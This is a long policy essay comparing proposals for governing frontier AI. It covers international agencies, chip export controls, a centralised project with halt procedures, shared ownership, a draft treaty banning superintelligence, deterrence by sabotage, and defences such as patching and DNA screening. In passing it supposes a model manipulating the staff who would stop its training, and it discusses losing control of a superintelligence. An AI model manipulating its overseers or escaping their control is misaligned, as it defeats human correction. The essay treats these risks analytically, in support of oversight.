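The plan starts with domestic regulation. A developer would have to notify its government before training a model with more than about 10²⁶ operations. Later it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the training is acceptably safe. Eventually it might need permission to train the model. The government would also check the developer's security, audit large data centres and decide whether the developer could release the finished model. A company that refused to cooperate couldn't buy enough chips to compete.

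An International AI Agency would then make these national systems consistent. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of government testing institutes, such as Britain's AISI. The institutes would first test models and compare results. Their governments would turn the best methods into common standards, and the agency would check whether companies and countries followed them. It might begin by comparing companies' published policies with independent test results. Inspections of the largest data centres would come last. Like the IAEA, the agency would also have to share the technology's benefits, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

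The third part, a Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's standards. Countries that make advanced AI chips would refuse to export large quantities to any country whose rules the agency hadn't found adequate. A country could regain access by fixing its rules.

Five places dominate the supply of these chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many production steps depend on one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A useful register of who owns the chips could begin with reports from only six companies. Hoarding wouldn't help a country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The restrictions would affect almost no one else, since these chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips.

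The last part is a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would train the largest models together. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which the United States led while allies shared the cost. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a computing cluster in the United States and train one model as a trial. If the trial went well, the partners would invest more. Chip makers would then sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively, until private developers had little choice but to join, even without a law banning their projects.

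Belfield ranks this partnership against private companies and a purely national project on seven qualities. He puts the partnership first on five of them, including resistance to misuse, and last on feasibility. He ranks a national project last on resistance to misuse because a single government could turn it against its own democracy. These are one author's judgements, and he says the question needs much more research. The reasoning is sensible, though, because a leader would find it harder to plan an abuse in secret if several governments and companies had to cooperate.

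The plan would help most with preventing theft. The research organisation RAND had defined five security levels, and when Belfield wrote, no company met even the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state takes the fourth or fifth level. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and answer questions about their finances and private lives. Companies are unlikely to impose this on their employees while competitors don't. A government could require it at a shared site, although the site would also be an exceptionally valuable target.

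China's absence is the plan's greatest weakness. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, and he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. He may well be right about espionage, but without China the agency would mainly reassure friendly governments about one another, and they need that reassurance least. The partnership might share some information with China, such as edited test results, to show that it wasn't preparing a surprise attack, but Chinese officials might not believe documents that their rivals had edited.

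The allies' position would be weak too. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions and only consult its allies, who could object or leave. Their threat to leave would be serious at the start, because the Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in chip production, but less so once the allies had closed their own projects and the best chips went only to the partnership. The licence order that Anthropic received in June 2026, which made no exception for allies, showed how little say foreigners may have.

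The chip agreement also depends on the United States being willing to withhold chips. Belfield assumed that export controls had enough bipartisan support to last, but the Commerce Department's later approvals for Chinese buyers cast doubt on that assumption. A country that can get chips through a trade deal has less reason to accept inspectors.

Belfield also explicitly assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. If better algorithms or distillation let developers build more capable models with less computing power, controlling chips will be less effective. Chip controls would also do nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

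### A centralised project with safeguards inside it

Whoever runs a central project will need rules for the people inside it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) provides the most detailed set. The paper considers a US government project, not an international one, and takes no position on whether the government should create it, but a joint project could adopt most of its seven safeguards.

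Before training a larger model than any before, the project's engineers would have to present a safety case to a civilian board of technical experts, who would need a supermajority to approve it. The engineers would return to the board after the main training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and whenever they wanted to give it access to more data or systems. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

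If an engineer notices something dangerous during training, she can have the training stopped at once. She contacts a designated colleague, who has no dealings with the model while on duty, so that the model can't manipulate the person who has to stop it. The engineer might have to justify the halt within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it in place. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse the engineer's power. Alternatively, staff could request a halt and auditors would have to review the request quickly, but this could be too slow in an emergency.

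Three of her other safeguards relate directly to misuse. Employees could dispute decisions through a formal channel, where a representative would argue for them to keep them anonymous. Internal auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its rules, while a separate team estimated the risk. A geopolitics division would prepare for emergencies, including the theft of a model's weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The remaining safeguards concern research by AI systems and technology for verifying future treaties.

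This is much stronger than the arrangement at OpenAI, where the chief executive can release a model without consulting the company's Safety Advisory Group. The project's leaders couldn't lawfully overrule the board, and a single government project would have no competitor to blame if it lowered its standards. It might still face pressure from China, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to remain free to abandon the race if it can't build AGI safely.

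However, the board would judge only whether a model was technically safe and have no say over how the government used it. If a president ordered the project to identify journalists' sources with a model that worked as intended, the board would have no technical reason to object. An employee might report the order to the inspector general, who could investigate it, but neither could veto it. Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power deserves serious attention but leaves it outside her proposal.

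An international project could fill part of this gap by putting several governments on the board and letting them vote on how the project's models are used. Belfield considers requiring unanimity, giving each country one vote, and weighting votes by contribution. He thinks all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the American government to keep the final decision. As the largest contributor, the United States would be best able to refuse a check on its power, even though it is the country that most needs one.

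### Shared ownership instead of a new agency

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) tries to avoid this problem by using existing institutions. Ordinary companies would develop AGI under their host government's rules, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. His model allows for one leading company or several. He argues that company law and property rights are better tested than any new treaty body, and that countries could start immediately.

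Foreign investors would share the profits and have votes, so their governments might feel less need to race or to sabotage the leading company. Wealthy and powerful people in the host country would own shares too, which would give them a reason to oppose a government takeover. Bostrom would even encourage rival powers to invest, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country.

He illustrates the model with three classes of shares. Class A shares carry 1 vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other important parties could receive class C shares.

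Under these rules, a small group could control the company even if many people owned shares. Suppose 90 percent of the shares were class A, 9 percent class B and 1 percent class C. For every 100 shares there would be 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes, and the owners of class C would have about 85 percent of them. If the founders held that class, the model would do little to stop a company's own leaders from misusing its technology. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widespread. However, founders who have control now would have to agree to give it up.

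This also weakens one of his arguments for the model. He compares fairness using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and 0.96 for an American project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else, so his model is slightly more equal on this measure. But the estimate only covers ownership, and influence would be less equal than ownership if some shares carried 1,000 times as many votes as others.

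The proposal is more useful against a government that wants to seize the company. The host government would promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreign investors to sell their shares. The company could keep some data centres abroad to deter the host from breaking this promise. Bostrom also suggests a remote switch for the data centres, with keys held by several countries. Two thirds of those countries, acting together, could halt the machines until the host respected the investors' rights.

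In principle, the same countries could use the switch if the host turned the technology against its own citizens. This would work only if the host hadn't already copied the model's weights to other machines. The host would also have to agree to the switch, and few governments would let other countries turn off something they considered vital to national security.

Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to the technology. A foreign shareholder in Anthropic in June 2026 would have kept their shares but lost access to the newest models. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict exports and that China would therefore continue its own projects, though perhaps with less urgency. His model also relies on the host government's rules to deal with criminals, so it would add little to existing law.

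Bostrom makes a reasonable case that a new international project would be slower to set up and harder to keep secure. One of his comparisons is Intelsat, the satellite organisation where countries' votes were roughly proportional to their investment and use. It produced a working network and earned a financial return, but the Soviet Union still built a rival. Neither shared ownership nor a joint project would by itself stop a government that wanted to build its own AGI.

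### International bodies and talks in late 2026

None of the international bodies and talks in the table can punish a developer or a government for misusing AI.

| Body or agreement | Who takes part | Can it inspect? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states and other participants | No | No |
| Network of government testing institutes | About ten countries and the EU | Its members can test models, generally with developers' consent | No |
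| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Not part of its declared purpose | Not part of its declared purpose |
| Leaders' call of September 2026 | Several national leaders, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France at its launch | No | No |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | No | No |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's experts summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks, and governments discuss policy at the Dialogue. Bostrom describes the UN proposals that led to them as relatively modest. Both bodies are limited to non-military uses, so even more powerful versions would leave out much of what governments might do with AI.

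China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and it had 29 signatories at its launch in Shanghai in July 2026. China has presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries benefit from AI. It is therefore closer to the access model than to an inspection agency. It could still reduce misuse by spreading common standards, or increase it by spreading capable models to governments that want to watch their citizens.

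The leaders' call of September 2026 is a public statement, so it binds its signatories politically but not legally. The four governments that hadn't signed at its launch are all permanent members of the UN Security Council, so any of them can veto sanctions. Their absence matters more than the number of signatures, because a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China.

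The European Commission, under the AI Act, is the closest thing to an international inspector with real penalties. The EU's members could give it these powers because they already had a common market, a court and decades of shared law. A worldwide agency would start with none of these. Even the EU's members kept control of national security.

The US-China dialogue has no such powers, but it includes the two governments that matter most. According to Axios, the United States announced the dialogue, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, in September 2026 after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could help against criminals. If American officials discovered a gang in China running a stolen model, they could warn Beijing, which could arrest the gang. It would help much less against an operation like GTG-1002, which Anthropic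 attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, because the complaint would go to the government suspected of sponsoring the operation.

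## Halting superintelligence or deterring its pursuit

Supporters of a halt don't believe anyone can safely hold superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, even with the right people supervising. They think rules on its use would come too late, so governments must stop anyone from building it. International agencies and joint projects, by contrast, are based on the assumption that someone can safely hold the most capable AI under the right supervision.

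Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn this view into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They mainly fear losing control of a superintelligence, since nobody knows how to make one reliably pursue human aims. They also address misuse. If a company did learn to control a superintelligence, they expect that one to ten people would command it, with little public oversight and possibly unrivalled economic and military power.

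The risk of criminal misuse is also part of the case for halting or deterring the pursuit of superintelligence. Some attacks, perhaps with engineered pathogens, may stay cheap to carry out and very hard to defend against. In cybersecurity, defenders might eventually win, but attackers could gain the ability to break into systems before anyone has repaired them.

The draft limits training because a model's abilities are hard to predict, and once a model has a catastrophic ability, governments have to guard every copy of its weights and watch how people use them. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, so it is also much easier to find than a criminal running a finished model.

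A ban has support well beyond this group. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, lists Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen among the supporters of a prohibition. He adds that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers want binding limits, up to and including a ban. The coalition is unusually broad, but the three Americans are former officials who cannot sign a treaty.

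### What the draft agreement would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the draft relies on the amount of computation used in training.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
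| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have made it illegal to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher and California's threshold is a hundred times higher, and developers that cross these thresholds only take on extra duties.

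Anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This removes the need to prove intent, which is a difficulty in almost every other attempt to prevent misuse. It also means a company with an innocent purpose could face the same response as a dangerous one.

Governments would then have to find the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to gather these clusters and submit a register of them, which it would update at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them under continuous monitoring. New chips would go on the register as factories produced them, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none.

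The limits on unregistered clusters and on training compute complement each other, because a small unregistered cluster isn't much use for a forbidden run. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

That calculation holds only if training methods stay roughly as they are. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take 10²² in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and an unregistered cluster could reach it in a week. The draft therefore restricts research into better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

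The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the proposal to accept. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or even teaching prohibited research, and inspectors could interview scientists and keep track of where they work. The proposal concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But a halt would slowly fail without these restrictions, so anyone who finds them intolerable has a good reason to reject the whole agreement.

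### Who would enforce it, and when would it end?

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under them would run the registers and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

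The council must approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, so either government could block one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both governments run their own intelligence operations and see everything the technical body learns.

It also lets a single member act on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, is trying to build superintelligence. That member may sabotage the project, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, and the council reviews the attack. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the others may still attack if it starts a forbidden project.

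The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a research field with years of success in making AI pursue human aims, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders could add others, such as a way to prevent extreme concentrations of power. People would therefore still have to build most of the institutions that other proposals rely on, but a halt would give them more time to do it.

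### What a halt gives up

A halt would have large drawbacks, and the draft acknowledges most of them. The world would forgo useful AI, investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. The draft responds that people could keep using today's models and developing specialised ones. That would preserve much of the present benefit, but it wouldn't help a patient whose disease could be cured only with the help of a more capable general model.

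Whether a halt is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who expects developers to keep control of AI and worries only about misuse has less reason to accept a halt. The draft itself says humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI that remains a tool. For someone with that view, the strongest remaining argument for a halt is that a controlled superintelligence could make its owners too powerful for anyone to remove.

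A halt could also reward whoever cheats. If the United States stopped alone, the draft estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. A government that secretly kept training would overtake those that obeyed, and would know its rivals had stopped. The draft relies on chip monitoring, informers and the threat of force to prevent this, but accepts that these might fail, and that leaders might then have to choose between tolerating a secret project and racing it.

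Military sites pose a further problem. The draft allows lighter inspection of facilities that matter for national security, because governments would otherwise refuse to join, but a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those same facilities.

Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and scientists would help authoritarian governments. The authors answer that letting a few people build superintelligence poses a much greater risk of authoritarianism. That may be true, but the surveillance would begin immediately, even though the danger it is meant to prevent might never arise.

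### The employees' request to pace development

Many people inside the industry want something milder. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

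They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. Fortune (2026) reports that one of their central concerns is recursive self-improvement, where each generation of AI helps create a more capable one. They think society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

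The letter contains no compute limit or ban, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that it doesn't call for a pause. The blogger thezvi, who would go somewhat further than the letter, reads it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a request to prepare for future coordination. A signatory could therefore train a larger model the next day without contradicting the letter.

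This makes the letter easy to sign, but it still has substance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no developer can risk slowing down alone. A developer that wants to slow down needs some way to know that its rivals have slowed too, which the tools would provide. The treaty's drafters recommend similar preparation, including research on verification and hotlines between American and Chinese officials. People who disagree about whether to halt could still agree to develop the means of halting.

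Waiting to use them also carries a risk. The draft calls for close monitoring of training, based on an August 2025 judgment that existing models couldn't obviously do much to advance AI research by themselves. Less than a year later, the letter's signatories were worried about models doing such research. If finished models can improve AI without a large training run, governments will also have to monitor how people use them, which is far more intrusive.

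### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, reject a moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret.

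*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence instead of a halt, under the name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each major power watches its rivals' AI projects, largely by spying, and threatens to wreck any project that appears to be a bid for dominance. A government that expects this response has little reason to make such a bid. Its rivals might begin with cyberattacks or disrupt the project's supply of chips, and in the extreme case fire missiles at its data centres.

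The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. The comparison is only partly right, because nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, whereas an AI project has to be sabotaged before it succeeds, based on what spies believe it is about to do.

Deterrence therefore needs a threshold that both sides recognise. The draft treaty sets one at 10²⁴ FLOP, but a "bid for dominance" has no numerical definition. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that automates its own improvement. But developers already use AI in their research, and it would be hard to say when ordinary automation had become a threat to another country's survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself treats thresholds and surveillance as unsolved problems.

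A government might bomb a harmless project if it overestimated a rival, or act too late if it underestimated one. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't detect a better algorithm discovered by a few researchers.

Both sides also need to stop after the first attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other covert attacks, only missiles would still work as a threat, and a government would have to choose between doing nothing and doing something close to war.

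In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that governments would threaten sabotage even without a written doctrine, so it is better to agree in advance on measures that make the threats more stable. This is a good answer to people who think the alternative is peaceful competition, but it is much less convincing as an argument against the draft treaty, which would give the same governments a common limit, inspectors and a procedure for disputes before anybody used force.

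The two positions are closer than their supporters make them sound. The treaty also depends on the threat of sabotage, and a mature version of MAIM might include shared off-switches and mutual monitoring. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments can agree on a limit first.

### Keeping chips and weights from terrorists

The threat of sabotage is meant to stop one state from dominating another, so it has little bearing on most misuse. A foreign power wouldn't attack a data centre if a gang used a model to steal hospital records, and it would be unlikely to do so if a government used AI against its own citizens.

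*Superintelligence Strategy* addresses misuse more directly in its nonproliferation plan. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that widely available AI with the skills of a hacker or a virologist would make it easier for terrorists to cause a catastrophe. They want governments to treat advanced chips somewhat like nuclear weapons material, with records of who holds them from the factory to the data centre. Developers would protect their models' weights from theft and keep safeguards on the services they sell.

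Securing AI chips and model weights could work even if deterrence doesn't. The United States and China disagree about which of them should lead in AI, but neither wants a terrorist group to make a pathogen. Each could secure its own chips and weights without trusting the other, and would benefit if the other did the same.

The two parts of the strategy are in some tension, however. Preventing theft requires very secure data centres, but mutual sabotage works only if rivals can still attack them. Engineers might reconcile the two by guarding the weights closely but leaving the power supply exposed. A government would still have to leave one of its most valuable assets deliberately open to attack, and trust that only its rivals, and no terrorists, would know how to exploit the weakness.

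### Sharing the deterrent among many states

MAIM leaves most countries dependent on what the United States and China decide. One proposal would give more countries the power to intervene. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. Every participating country could monitor the work and help halt it, usually through collective off-switches, or act alone to stop it in extreme cases.

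This double arrangement is meant to stop the organisation itself from becoming a tyrant. If its managers tried to use the models to seize power, member states could shut the machines down. If a member state misbehaved, the organisation could cut off its access to computing power. Because so much of the computing would happen in one system, inspectors could look for dangerous uses of AI as well as forbidden training. Neither MAIM nor the draft treaty covers inspection for dangerous uses in much detail.

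Countries such as France and Britain could start the process by forming an open coalition and announcing in advance what would make them intervene, in the hope that this pressure would persuade the leading powers to join. This is a bold plan for countries that build few of the most capable models. The United States could ignore them or regard their announcement as a threat.

Sharing the deterrent among twenty countries rather than two would also create many more chances for a false alarm to start a crisis. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger, but a member that can act alone in an emergency could bypass the requirement. The case for sharing is strongest for off-switches that pause a machine without damaging it, because a mistaken shutdown could be reversed within hours.

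### The models that already exist

Neither a halt nor deterrence would take existing models away from the people who misuse them. Miotti's essay opens with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the essay, General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, said the model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. But a ban on superintelligence would not remove Mythos, GPT-6 Astra (which took over AISI's hardest test network), or any open-weight model that people have downloaded.

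The draft treaty would do a little to prevent misuse of existing models, including open ones, because its limit on further training would block major upgrades to them. But anyone could own 16 chips without registering them, and a single cyberattack needs far less computing power than those chips provide. The treaty's inspectors would also be looking for forbidden training rather than misuse.

Supporters of a halt can reply that it would still help defenders. At present, a company that repairs its software may face attackers with a more capable model a few months later. If models stopped improving, each repair would last longer, and defenders could gradually fix the flaws that today's models can find. Hospitals and power companies would benefit substantially, but only as fast as they installed the repairs.

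## Wide access and social resilience

Some people doubt that any law, treaty or halt can contain capable AI for long. The knowledge needed to train it is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect criminals to get dangerous abilities whatever regulators do, and would rather make the attacks fail. They also think containment does harm, because it concentrates power in the few companies or governments that keep the best models and shuts out most of the people who defend hospitals, banks and power stations. Those defenders gain most from a new model when they can use it before attackers have anything as good.

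In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the fullest version of this view. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people still in control. Their main example of misuse is phishing, in which fraudulent emails are used to steal passwords. Stopping a model from writing persuasive emails would hinder honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

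They call the opposite approach nonproliferation, which covers export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights. They think it is nearly unenforceable and brittle. A country that relied on keeping a model secret and neglected its other defences would be exposed as soon as somebody stole the weights. If most software depended on the same two or three models, an attack that exploited a weakness in one would spread everywhere, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

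The policy advice doesn't depend entirely on the comparison with electricity. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison but accepts that the policy conclusions may be right, since faster attackers make it more dangerous to slow down defenders. A bigger problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor are reassured by how slowly organisations adopt new technology. Hospitals adopt it slowly because mistakes can kill patients, but a criminal gang has no safety regulator or procurement department, so slow adoption could easily leave the defenders behind.

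### Weights, access and defences

People who favour wide access may be asking for any of three policies, which have different effects on misuse.

| Policy | Who decides who gets the model? | Can anyone reverse it? | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | Nobody, after the release | No | Every defender can have a private copy, and so can every attacker |
| Sell access widely | The developer, account by account | Yes | Many defenders get the model, and attackers have to get past safeguards and monitoring |
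| Strengthen society's defences | Not applicable | Yes, by cutting the budget | Attacks fail more often, whichever model the attacker used |

It is consistent to want stronger defences and oppose the release of model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they recommend pursuing open releases only "cautiously", because these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

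OpenAI's April 2026 principles support wide access and stronger defences but don't call for open weights. Altman contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people. As The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out, he doesn't offer a market of many competing providers as an alternative. OpenAI would still control the AGI its customers use. Altman also expects that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of its users' freedom for resilience, so he doesn't treat access and resilience as the same thing.

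Open weights spread power much better than hosted access does. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost the model in one evening. Nobody could have cut off people running an open model on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other benefits: users can adapt an open model and keep their data private, and researchers can study its internal workings. A hospital, for example, could look for vulnerabilities in its own network without revealing them to a foreign company.

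Open models also refuse fewer requests, which makes them as useful to criminals as to security professionals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

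### Finding and repairing software flaws

To prevent an attack on a software flaw, somebody has to find the flaw, write a fix and release it, and users have to install the fix before an attacker exploits the flaw. AI has made finding flaws much faster. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Anthropic, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high severity. Mozilla then got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

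Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.) This is plausible for Firefox, although nobody can tell from a count of repaired bugs how many remain. Mozilla has a full-time security team and most copies of Firefox update themselves, but much of the world's software has no such team and doesn't update automatically.

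Mozilla pays for Firefox's repairs, but volunteers maintain a lot of the open-source code that large companies rely on. Somebody else has to pay for that work, most likely those companies, governments or a charity. Altman has promised to use a significant amount of the OpenAI Foundation's money for resilience, and he says open-source software needs securing. That is welcome, but the foundation can change its priorities, so a legal duty would be more dependable. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, requires manufacturers to supply security updates for digital products they sell in Europe.

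Even if manufacturers have a duty to supply updates, hospitals still have to install them. A hospital may have to take a scanner out of service, test the new software and pay staff to do both. Health regulators could set deadlines for installation, but hospitals without a budget for the work would probably produce paperwork and install few updates. The health ministry would have to pay for the work in publicly funded hospitals.

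### Screening DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks

A series of obstacles outside the model can help protect against biological weapons, much as patches protect software. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code generally needs synthetic DNA, and most people would have to order it from a company. The company can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. If something looks wrong, an expert reviews the order and may refuse it or call the police.

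Narayanan and Kapoor want to tackle the biological risk by screening orders for genetic material. They add that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since dangerous information is already online. This goes too far, because if models let more people get as far as placing an order, screeners will face more attempts and will miss some. Models might also help design sequences that screening databases don't recognise, though AI can improve the screening too.

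A legislature has to require screening, because a company that screens voluntarily pays for the checks and may lose impatient customers to one that doesn't. The United States took a weaker approach in 2024, when a federal framework required researchers with government grants to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. A condition on grants doesn't cover buyers who use private money, and even a national law wouldn't cover sellers abroad.

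If a dangerous order gets through, disease surveillance may catch the outbreak early. Laboratories can test sewage and patient samples for unusual pathogens. Public health agencies have to pay for this, since nobody can sell an early warning only to subscribers. Altman also calls for "pathogen-agnostic" countermeasures, which work without advance knowledge of the germ. Good masks and air filters are examples. The OpenAI Foundation could fund research on them, but governments would have to buy enough for a whole population. These measures don't prevent an attack, but they could greatly reduce the number of deaths.

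### How far behind are open models?

Restrictions on access are meant to allow time to build these defences. How much time they allow depends on how quickly open models catch up with restricted ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. Its researchers combined many benchmarks into one score for each model and, because the scores are uncertain, recalculated them many times from resampled data. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the best closed model. They counted it as a match if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the comparisons. This is a generous test, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the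 closed model's.

The real gap between open and closed models may be even wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong analysis, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

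AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated company network with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has only a few such networks. It also didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

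The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar estimate from Lyptus Research, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar but newer one for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Ability tested | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
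| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The average lag between open models and the leading closed ones is a poor guide to the gap after the next big jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking when it appeared in April. For a while, open models appeared to be far behind. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the Chinese model on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

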